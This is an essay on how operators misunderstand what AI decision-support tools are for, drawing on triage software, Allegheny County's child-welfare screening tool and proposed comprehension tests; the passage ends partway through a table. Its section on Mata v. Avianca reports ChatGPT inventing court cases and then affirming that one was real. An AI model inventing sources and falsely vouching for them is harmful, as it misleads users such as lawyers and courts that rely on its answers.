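# Whether Operators Understand What an AI Decision-Support System Is For

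## How a system's purpose and its users' beliefs come apart

A decision-support system is software whose output a person uses to make a decision. Hospitals use such systems to move urgent scans to the front of a queue, child-welfare agencies to score families for risk, and air-defence crews to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Engineers design each system for a particular decision about particular cases, but its users may believe it does something else. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that "Technology must be fit for purposes, and users must understand those purposes". A system that is fit for its purpose can still hurt people if its users misunderstand that purpose.

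In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) found enough cases of working systems causing harm in the wrong setting to give them their own category, "integration harm". The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that depends on press reports. Journalists favour spectacular incidents, so Hoffmann suspects that the archive underrepresents integration harm.

The provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, puts the system to use, and the operator is the person who uses its output in their work. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider designed the system, including its users, cases and conditions. For example, BriefCase-Triage is a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Its statement of intended purpose, on file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA),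 covers one type of scan, patients aged 18 and over, trained specialists, and the single task of flagging suspected cases to help staff decide what to look at first. A purpose mismatch is a difference between the intended purpose and what operators believe the system is for.

### Three levels of cause

Kahn and colleagues examine possible causes of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even against contrary evidence, at three levels. The first is the user's experience, familiarity with the technology, and confidence in the system and in themselves, which they illustrate with Tesla's driver assistance. The second is technical design, which includes how the system works, how the interface presents information and what feedback the user gets. The third is the organisation, whose training, procedures and doctrine led the US Army and Navy to treat two very similar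 air-defence systems, Patriot and AEGIS, very differently. Time pressure, workload and stress can worsen the bias at any level, but Kahn and colleagues do not examine them.

Kahn and colleagues base their case for technical design on aviation. Airbus builds hard limits into its flight controls that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing uses soft limits that a pilot who insists can override. They judge that either approach works as long as the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Boeing explained too little when it added MCAS, software meant to help prevent stalls, to the 737 Max. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and US accident investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed they would when it classified the hazard. The pilots were trained professionals whose understanding of the aircraft had been correct before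 Boeing changed it.

The same levels apply to mistaken beliefs about a system's purpose, although overreliance is a different subject and three illustrative cases cannot show how much each level contributes. Operators can form a false belief about purpose from what they bring to the job, what they infer from the screen, or what their employer asks of them.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a pilot on autopilot might let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the change. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the classic experiment on errors of commission, a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. An automated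 checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

Those terms describe single mistakes. For patterns of behaviour, the field still uses Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 vocabulary. Use means that the operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, and it commonly follows from false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate (the share of cases that really have the condition), and operators start ignoring the alarm. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse promotes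 both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may originate in a design or management decision.

Writers use "misuse" in at least three ways. In Parasuraman and Riley's sense, a radiologist who uses a tool for its intended purpose can still misuse it by relying on it too much. Hoffmann reserves the word for people who intend harm. Regulators use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to mean use outside the intended purpose that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. This involves no malice and does not necessarily involve excessive trust.

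### Ignorance of purpose, ignorance of performance, and overreliance

People often call three different failures "overtrust". An operator may not know what a system is for, may not know how well it works, or may know both and still rely on it too much.

Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation*, a review of several decades of research, that trust in a machine rests on three kinds of information: its purpose (why it was developed), its process (how it operates) and its performance (what it does, and how reliably). A person can have one kind and lack another. A nurse who understands that a triage tool only reorders a queue may still believe that it catches every case, and a lecture on its accuracy would help. The lecture would not help a nurse who can quote the tool's error rate from the brochure but believes that it makes diagnoses.

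Overreliance despite knowledge is harder to identify. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) allow for it in their category of action errors, in which people knowingly choose the option with the worse expected outcome. They distinguish these from appraisal errors, in which people misjudge the value of the automated or manual option. Jovchevski and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A loan officer thinks a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and a scoring system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few people whose income varies as this applicant's does, but defers to it anyway because it has usually been right.

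Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, in which the operator has looked at the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. In the weak form, the operator never checks. They cite two experiments for the strong form. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour-cell percentages with AI advice. They dropped their own assessment in favour of the advice in 67 of these, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. In Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment, participants decided whether to cooperate with another player based on that player's record. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. In both experiments, people set aside their own judgement. Setting aside what they know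 about the tool's limits is a further step, and the fictional loan officer is still the clearest example of it.

Jovchevski and colleagues also count a case as automation bias only if there was evidence that the operator could reasonably have recognised as contradicting the system. A ward nurse who cannot read a brain scan and takes a missing alert as good news is therefore misinformed rather than biased, and urging the nurse to be more sceptical would not help.

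The three failures can look identical from outside. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of applicants for British visas. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a flagged test invalid. Over three years the software flagged an implausibly high 97% of recordings, and the reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid. The British government cancelled visas based on their lists. Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' decisions to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but notes that it is unclear whether they had any expertise or training in comparing voices. The results don't show whether the reviewers thought the software's finding was already the verdict, didn't know its error rate, or had doubts and suppressed them.

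### Five forms of purpose mismatch

Operators can misunderstand what a system predicts. A model that predicts who is likely to fall, for example, does not identify what would prevent the fall. For *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) followed an English organisation for six months as it introduced a machine-learning tool into a programme to prevent falls among older people. Those involved took the factors that most influenced the tool's predictions as a guide to the care each person needed, but these turned out to be factors that a service could not change.

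The time horizon may differ too. Reinmund and colleagues, who also reviewed 22 long-running studies of such tools, report that child-welfare case workers may be weighing a child's immediate danger while the tool scores the long-term risk that someone will refer the family again. A low score therefore doesn't mean the child is safe now. This example also involves a mismatch of quantity, since a new referral is not the same event as harm to a child, and in practice these mismatches often occur together.

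Users can also misunderstand which cases a system covers. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence in breast cancer patients who have completed curative treatment. Another team used it to choose primary therapy, and inadequate treatment recommendations followed. Similarly, software that detects large vessel occlusions, blockages of the big arteries in the brain that cause many strokes, usually covers only some of those arteries. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) reports a year-long evaluation of one such tool in a Dutch hospital. The tool found 69% of the blockages it was intended to detect, but only 51% when blockages anywhere in the brain were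 counted. The hospital's doctors had a low opinion of the tool, and the department stopped using it for this task. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest false expectations as one possible reason, alongside the fact that 69% was not very good.

Operators who use a system on the right patients may still misunderstand which step of the decision its output is meant for. In April 2022, the FDA sent health care providers a letter about stroke software, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The software flags suspected blockages so that a specialist reads those scans sooner. It cannot rule out a blockage, and every scan stays in the reading queue. The FDA said information from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know this, and warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The letter is good evidence that this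 misunderstanding occurs, but it does not show how often because it gives no count of cases.

The last form concerns how far the output binds the person who receives it. NarxCare, a program that American doctors and pharmacists consult about controlled drugs, scores each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Hoffmann notes that the company behind it presents the score as information, not a decision. Many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some the police can view the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences treat the score as close to a limit on what they can prescribe, and patients with real pain go without the drugs.

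Those doctors probably don't believe anything false. Many presumably know that the score is advisory and have good reason to act as if it were not. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues do not count NarxCare as a case of automation bias. They treat a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers the same way, because many respondents did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them to reduce the personal and professional risk of a decision. Explaining the tool's purpose would change little in either setting. The working conditions do not fit the stated purpose, and training staff without changing those conditions leaves the problem in place. European Union device law has the same problem. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses stated purpose to distinguish software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one,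 but the software's actual influence depends on how people behave.

Mismatch can lead to underuse as well as overreliance. Reinmund and colleagues found that practitioners rely on a tool selectively or inconsistently when their aims differ from what it predicts, and so miss what they could have learned from its predictions.

All five forms require the system to have a fixed purpose that users' beliefs can be compared with. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed purpose because it is built for many tasks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes one doctor who asks a model to check an X-ray for lung cancer and another who asks it to rule out an abscess. Each prompt can introduce a use that nobody assessed.

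Not every departure from a system's purpose is a mistake. Doctors have long used authorised products for purposes other than those authorised, a practice called off-label use. In the survey behind *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, respondents were split on whether clinicians should use AI strictly for its designed purpose, and one noted that doctors prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Even those who wanted some freedom accepted that it was risky and called for safeguards. A clinician who knowingly uses a system outside its purpose may be reckless or may be right, but this is not a purpose mismatch, because the clinician understands what the system is for.

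### Where the false beliefs come from

Some mistaken beliefs about a system come from experience with other systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that could be less capable. They also report that slight familiarity with a technology can produce unwarranted confidence. Carrying trust over is hard to avoid with AI assistants, because products that look alike differ in what they can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who assumes that an assistant has looked up the current documentation before answering. Such an assumption can be right or wrong depending on the tool, the date and the subscription tier.

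Early success can give operators a mistaken idea of what a system is for. Lee and See observe that people watch how a system performs, infer how it works, and from that infer what its designers meant it to do. Operators who haven't been told the purpose will therefore infer one from experience. If the system is repeatedly right about a question it was never designed to settle, they come to believe that it settles that question. Patriot had a decade-old record of success when its crews went to war in 2003, and Kahn and colleagues count that record among the reasons the crews trusted the system without question.

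Colleagues pass on their beliefs about a system. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip shape people's trust in things they have had no direct contact with. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), decision-makers in every field covered said they viewed AI more favourably as they saw more of it, especially where their organisation had adopted it. They also decided whether to use it partly on the basis of beliefs about its abilities that were not always accurate. Staff can easily take an employer's decision to buy a system as a judgement that it suits their work. Marketing can give the same impression, and Tesla's driver assistance is the usual example.

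Operators can do least about the misunderstandings that come from managers' demands. Reinmund and colleagues trace mismatched objectives to the design stage, when managers decide early what the system will predict, with a goal such as long-term savings in mind, and nobody asks what front-line staff need to decide. Staff then receive a score and reasonably assume it answers their own question. Managers can also keep insisting on a belief long after the evidence contradicts it. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters using evidence from a faulty accounting system. The system was not AI, but Kahn and colleagues include the case because people believed in an unlikely wave of theft rather than accept that the computer was wrong.

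Most of this evidence concerns how much people trust a system, and very little of it records what they thought the system was for. Inferring one from the other is plausible, but it is still an inference. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, points out that operators usually did not build the system and are even less likely than its developers to know the limits of its training. The society concludes that holding operators accountable for the system's performance is inappropriate. That seems right for limits nobody disclosed, but less clearly right where a deployer explained the system's purpose and an operator ignored it.

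### A worked example: the scan queue

The FDA's *Product Classification* has an entry for triage software that analyses medical images and identifies or prioritises the urgent ones for clinicians to review. An imaginary tool of this type flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy patients unflagged (its specificity). It analyses images from 1,000 patients in a stroke unit, where 20% are ill, and then from 1,000 patients in a setting where only 2% are.

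| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Ill patients not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Unflagged patients who are healthy | 720 of 740 (97%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |

Used as designed in the stroke unit, the tool moves 260 scans to the front of the queue, and 180 of those patients get help sooner. The 20 ill patients it misses wait their ordinary turn. A radiologist, who reads every scan, still finds their illness, but later than if the tool had flagged it.

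Now suppose that staff come to read "no flag" as "healthy" and stop looking at the other 740 scans, or only glance at them. They will then miss the 20 cases that the software missed. Nothing about the software has to change for this to happen, including its error rate. Experience will not correct the staff quickly, because 97% of the unflagged patients really are healthy, and someone who checked would open 37 scans on average for each missed case. The system's early success thus leads staff to misunderstand its purpose. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* shows the size of the risk in real hospitals. It compares one stroke program with radiologists and reports that the program alone would have missed 11 blockages that doctors could have treated by removing the clot.

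Moving the tool to the setting where 2% are ill creates a different problem. Five flags in six are now false, so the front of the queue fills with healthy people. An operator who learned in the stroke unit that a flag is usually right will now be wrong most of the time. One who notices the false alarms may start to ignore all flags, the route to disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described, and the 18 patients the tool correctly flagged would then lose their priority. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move. HFES warns that AI performs worse in conditions unlike those of its training, so a real move could lower both.

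Flags can be unreliable even when the base rate is well above 2%. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* reports on a stroke tool in clinical use with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 85%. Only 53% of its flags were right, which implies that about 15% of the patients had a blockage. A flag was therefore unreliable as a diagnosis, but the tool still seems to have been useful for ordering work. After its introduction, the average time to a radiology report fell from about 31 minutes to 22.

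## Finding out what users think the system is for

Hospital staff who use a triage tool may start to treat unflagged scans as healthy. The tool's error rate cannot show this, so someone has to find it out from the staff. The five-step procedure below does this with methods from tests of medical devices and drug labels and from workplace field research. A provider can run it before launch, and a deployer can run it on a system already in service. The methods are well established separately, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

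### The procedure

The tester first writes down the system's intended purpose in a few sentences that cover what the output means, what period it covers, which cases the system handles, which step of the decision the output informs and how much weight it should carry there. Without a written version, almost any sensible answer from an operator will sound right.

The tester then asks operators, one at a time and with no documents in view, to say in their own words what the system is for. Open questions work best, such as "What does a flag mean?" and "What do you do when there isn't one?" A question like "Does the tool diagnose, or does it only prioritise?" gives the answer away.

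Next, operators sort realistic cases into "use" and "do not use", with a reason for each. The most informative cases fall just outside the system's purpose, since anyone can reject an absurd one. BriefCase-Triage covers only patients aged 18 and over, so its cases should include a 17-year-old. The reasons matter because an operator can sort a case correctly by accident. Someone who puts the 17-year-old in "do not use" because clots are rare at that age doesn't know that the tool excludes minors.

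The tester also watches operators at work and asks about particular decisions soon afterwards, because operators have time to think when they sort cards but may not at the end of a busy shift.

Finally, the tester compares all of this with the written purpose and assigns each difference to one of the five forms of mismatch. For an imaginary tool that flags suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries, the questions and the telltale answers might look like this:

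| Form of mismatch | Question or case | Answer that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system predicts | "What does a flag tell you about the patient?" | "How bad the stroke is." |
| Time horizon | No flag this morning, new symptoms tonight | "We've already ruled out a blockage." |
| Which cases it covers | A suspected blockage in an artery outside the tool's range | "It would have flagged that." |
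| Which step it informs | An unflagged scan in a long queue | "That one doesn't need reading." |
| How far it binds | A flagged scan that looks normal to the radiologist | "I have to treat it as a stroke." |

An operator whose answer differs from the written purpose may still be right. If nearly everyone gives the same "wrong" answer, the written purpose may describe a job that nobody in the workplace does. Some operators, like the doctors who consult NarxCare, know the purpose but have reasons to act against it.

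### Why "Do you understand the system?" fails

Operators who are asked whether they understand what a system is for have to judge their own understanding. Anyone with a false belief about the purpose will answer yes in good faith, because a false belief feels no different from a true one. Yes is also the safe answer when an employer is asking. The question doesn't specify what counts as understanding, so an operator who only knows which button to press can also answer yes. Survey questions for drivers work better when they are about particular actions, such as taking both hands off the wheel.

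Asking the provider's staff what users understand is no more reliable. In *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) interviewed five developers and five scientists at a research centre where scientists were slow to adopt the in-house AI software. When they asked the scientists to demonstrate the software, every scientist they observed struggled with the command line, which the developers had considered basic knowledge. One developer admitted to assuming that users had a certain background, and to probably often being wrong. The study was small, and it found a gap in operating skill rather than a misunderstanding of purpose. Still, the developers misjudged the scientists despite working in the same building.

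People misreport what they do as well as what they know. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk in each reported case and staff decide which families to investigate. One worker said that the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers watched this worker switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the worker explained, although the score was below the level that makes investigation mandatory. Had the researchers relied on interviews alone, they would have recorded that the score did not influence this worker.

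The county once asked its workers how confident they were that the tool could accurately assess the risk of a future report or of a child's removal from home. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this question, though precise, may have been the wrong one. A worker can be sure that the tool predicts those events well and still think the prediction doesn't help in deciding whom to investigate.

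### What the call screeners in Allegheny County believed

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went into service in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to produce a score from 1 to 20. Its first version predicted how likely a child was to be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if it did. It showed the higher of the two scores. Since 2018 the tool has predicted only foster care. A foster-care score of 18 or more makes investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagrees must override it and explain why.

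Accounts of the tool's purpose differ on the time horizon. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes it as a way to help find high-risk cases when a call leaves the immediate or long-term risk unclear. According to Kawakami and colleagues, its designers meant it to complement workers' focus on the near term with a long-term forecast. One call screener had always heard that it was for finding families who might otherwise be overlooked. Testers who started from different statements of purpose would count different answers as mistakes.

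Kawakami and colleagues visited the office twice within two weeks in 2021 and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the call screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked workers to think aloud while deciding, then interviewed all 13. Cheng and colleagues, an overlapping team, drew on the same visits, so the two papers' interviews are not independent evidence.

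Workers in the study judged whether a child was safe now. One call screener described asking callers whether there was food in the fridge and whether the children had sheets on their beds. Cheng and colleagues observe that a child in a house without food would starve in less than two years. The workers also doubted that the predicted events were good signs of abuse. They said that divorced parents report each other out of spite, and that some children enter foster care after a family conflict that involves no abuse.

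Most of this does not involve a false belief about the tool's purpose. One supervisor worried that call screeners would take "risk" to mean immediate danger, but Kawakami and colleagues found that the screeners had some awareness of what the term meant in the tool. Some workers rejected the idea of basing decisions on long-term risk. Others were open to it but did not know how a two-year forecast should affect today's decision. Workers like these could pass a test that only required them to state the tool's purpose, so a tester would also have to ask how the score should change what they do.

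How far workers must follow the score is a separate question. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. Some said this belief occasionally led them to agree with the tool against their own judgement. The worker who said "I have to recommend it" may have believed the score was binding, or may have known it was advisory but expected trouble for ignoring it. Observation cannot show which is true, but asking "What would happen if you recommended the opposite?" might.

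The workers' clearest errors concerned how the tool calculated its score. The county had deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. The workers compensated by betting on scores before they appeared and by rerunning cases with a family member left out. Many of their guesses were right. But they believed adding people to a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowers it. Some also thought the type of allegation had little or no effect, when the model had used it since 2018. A tester should record such errors separately from errors about purpose, although they too affect decisions. A worker who thinks the allegation doesn't affect the score may count it twice, once through the score and once through their own judgement.

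A long time horizon is not a fault in itself. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the screening tool with Hello Baby, another of the county's predictive models that estimates long-term risk. Hello Baby needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, and its universal tier provides a safety net for families the data miss. Workers use the screening tool, however, to help decide whether to investigate a family today, so they need to know whether a child is safe now.

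### When workers corrected the tool

If the call screeners had taken the score for a verdict, they would have followed it when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to check this because of a software fault. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw miscalculated scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered January 2015 to December 2017. After they removed cases in which screeners had no choice, 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) remained, involving 27,575 records of individual children.

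Workers responded to the tool by choosing cases more in line with the scores, though they still sent about 45% of referrals for investigation. Among referrals with a recalculated foster-care score of 18 or more, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Yet the workers' decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the scores on their screens. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score the fault had made too low, and about 30% of the rest.

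Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. When the tool displayed investigation as mandatory, they sent the case for investigation 66% of the time overall, and 57% of the time when that label was a mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the study with more robust statistics in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found a slight automation bias where closing a case required a supervisor's approval, but workers appropriately overrode the tool in most cases.

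Agreement with the recalculated score shows only that workers' decisions were closer to what the model would have predicted, not that they were right. The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence of that. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and for 15% of the rest. According to Kawakami and colleagues, investigators do not see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly.

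De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught the errors because they still had the call and the original records, and because they had learned to decide without a score. They ask whether staff hired later would do as well. By the time of the 2021 visits, four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool. The mismatch of objectives may even have helped, since errors in the score have less effect on people who base their decisions on something else.

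Cheng and colleagues studied the same question by looking at racial disparities. They compared the decisions workers made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those the tool would have made alone if the county had investigated every case that scored 15 or more. Under the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. The county then supplied updated data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) that the main results held. A summary on the website of the research group GroupLens, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), gives the revised gaps as 18 points for the tool and 7 for the workers.

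In the original analysis, the tool alone was also more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% against 46.5%. But Cheng and colleagues had to define accuracy by later reports and removals, the kinds of events the tool predicts but the workers were not trying to predict. A deployer who judges operators by how well they predict what the system predicts will usually find them less accurate than the system, and may wrongly conclude that they should defer to it.

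The newest study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), finds benefits from the tool as workers actually used it. It analyses referrals from 2010 to 2020 and estimates that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points and roughly halved the gap in removals within three months, reducing it by about 1.7 points. Needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, and they too measure errors by later removals. The effects on the racial gaps were concentrated among high-risk referrals, where investigation is usually the default. A default can change decisions whether or not the people making them accept the system's purpose, so good results do not prove that operators understand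 what a system is for.

### Evidence from other workplaces

A 2026 review by Reinmund and colleagues lists "mismatched objectives" as one of 11 problems that recur when health and welfare services adopt machine learning. The researchers checked and refined the list in five workshops with 15 practitioners, who placed each problem at the stage of work where it is most likely to arise. Mismatched objectives are most likely to arise when people interpret an output, and questions about cause and effect that the tool was not built to answer are most likely to arise later, when people decide how to act on it. An observer who leaves once the operator has read the score will therefore miss some mismatches. The review does not report how many of its 22 studies contain each problem, and its example of mismatched objectives is again child welfare, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than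 of how common it is.

Interviews can also reveal false beliefs about AI in general. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. One of the participants in law said people assume without good reason that AI is neutral and objective. A participant from medicine said clinicians with little exposure to modern methods struggle to tell a good model from a bad one. Five of the 16 were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners, and much of what the participants said about false beliefs was about other people's beliefs, not their own. Such interviews are useful for deciding what to test for, but they cannot replace testing the operators themselves.

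### A lawyer's idea of ChatGPT

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, but users can still misunderstand what kind of system it is. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had got them from ChatGPT. He told the court that he had thought it was a kind of search engine and had not realised that it could make cases up.

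His attempt to check the cases followed from the same belief. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. Asking a search engine to confirm a source makes some sense, because it looks the source up. ChatGPT produced both the case and the confirmation by generating plausible text.

The judge fined Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the brief and their firm a total of $5,000, largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after the airline and the court had questioned them. He did not treat the mistaken belief itself as the offence. Schwartz would presumably have said yes if someone had asked him beforehand whether he understood ChatGPT well enough to use it. It would have been better to ask him where the cases it gave him came from. Many assistants now search the web, so a tester has to ask about the version the operators use.

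Such cases have become routine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. By November 2025 it held more than 500, and he was finding several new ones a day. Even two a day since then would bring the total to well over 1,200 by the end of 2026. Many involve people without a lawyer. The database contains only fabrications that someone noticed and a court discussed, and readers cannot tell from it how many of those responsible believed what Schwartz believed. Some probably knew the risk and did not check. One participant in Yu and colleagues' interviews said that using ChatGPT for legal work had become slightly shameful, which suggests that word of the danger had spread through the profession by 2025, even though fabrications continued.

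### Comprehension tests for devices and drug labels

Makers of medical devices already have to test whether people can use a product safely. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment, the FDA asks them to watch representative users carry out critical tasks under realistic conditions. Some of those tasks consist of knowing something, such as which patients must not receive a treatment. Testers cannot observe whether users know this, so the guidance adds knowledge tasks, in which testers ask about the information directly with open, neutrally worded questions.

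Knowledge tasks matter more for decision-support systems than for most devices. A radiologist might read an unflagged scan quickly because the scan is simple or because the software raised no alarm. These look the same to an observer, who can tell them apart only by asking a question such as "What did you take the missing flag to mean?"

Tests of labels on non-prescription drugs go further, because buyers may have nobody to correct them. In a label comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about imaginary cases, such as whether a man with a stomach ulcer may take the drug for a headache. FDA guidance from 2010 advises companies to include people with limited reading skills and to set the required share of correct answers in advance. A separate self-selection study asks people whether the drug is suitable for them, given their medical history. Someone can answer every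 question about the man correctly and still overlook their own ulcer. Similarly, an operator who can recite a system's purpose may not notice that the next patient falls outside it, so the procedure includes both a statement and a sorting task.

Label studies test buyers who have just read the label, which makes sense because buyers can read it just before taking the drug. This method doesn't suit operators, who may have read the instructions for use months ago or never. A tester who hands out the instructions first will measure reading comprehension instead of the beliefs operators bring to work.

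### How many people to test

Suppose that a share *p* of all users misunderstand the purpose. If the tester picks *n* of them at random, the chance that none of them misunderstands is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 15 testers understand what the system is for, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of users who misunderstand it is still 18%, or nearly one in five. Bringing the bound below 5% requires 59 testers if none of them misunderstand, or 93 if one does.

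| People tested | Upper bound if nobody misunderstands | Chance of finding a misunderstanding that 10% of users share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 99.8% |

Fifteen is the usual group size because the FDA's guidance gives it as the minimum for each distinct group of users in a final validation test. The guidance cites research by Laura Faulkner, who tested 60 people on one piece of software and then drew random groups from them. Groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known usability problems, and 97% on average. This is a good reason to use 15 people to look for problems that the designers can then fix, but if none of the 15 has a particular misunderstanding, that is only weak evidence that it is rare.

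The formula also assumes that the people tested are a random sample of a large group. Volunteers are likely to be keener and better informed than their colleagues, in which case the true share could exceed the bound. Radiologists, nurses and porters may hold different beliefs about the same system, so testing 20 of each gives a sample of 20 for each group, not 60. A hospital with only 12 stroke specialists does not need the formula, because it can test all of them.

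The tester should decide how many people to test before starting, because adding people until the bound looks acceptable makes the bound too optimistic. If a misunderstanding turns up, the provider should correct its cause and repeat the test with new people, because the original group has already heard the questions.

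## Writing the statement of intended purpose

A vague statement of purpose is useless to testers, who compare operators' answers with it. Suppose a provider says that its software "supports clinicians in managing sepsis", a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One nurse thinks the software picks out patients who need examining, another thinks it confirms the diagnosis, and a doctor thinks it helps decide when to stop antibiotics. The statement fits all three beliefs, so the tester has no grounds for calling any of them a mismatch.

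### The seven parts of a usable statement

The provider of this imaginary tool could write instead:

> The software helps nurses and doctors on general medical and surgical wards decide which patients to examine next for possible sepsis. Every hour it estimates the probability that a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria within the next six hours, and it shows an alert if the estimate is 10% or higher. It covers inpatients aged 18 and over who are not already being treated for sepsis. It needs vital signs from the past four hours and a nurse or doctor who can reach the patient within 30 minutes. An alert is a reason to examine the patient, but the lack of one is not a reason to skip or delay an examination. The software is not for diagnosing sepsis or ruling it out, choosing or stopping antibiotics, or deciding who can go home.

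Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis that an international group of specialists published in 2016, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a standard score of organ failure. Each of the new statement's seven parts guards against a mistake that the old wording allowed.

| Part | What the sepsis statement specifies | A mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Whom to examine next | Using the estimate to choose a treatment |
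| Output and what it measures | Probability of meeting Sepsis-3 within six hours | Reading 30% as a measure of how ill the patient is |
| Users | Ward nurses and doctors | A bed manager using the alerts to allocate beds |
| Cases | Adults on general wards, not yet in treatment for sepsis | Using it in the maternity unit, where normal vital signs differ |
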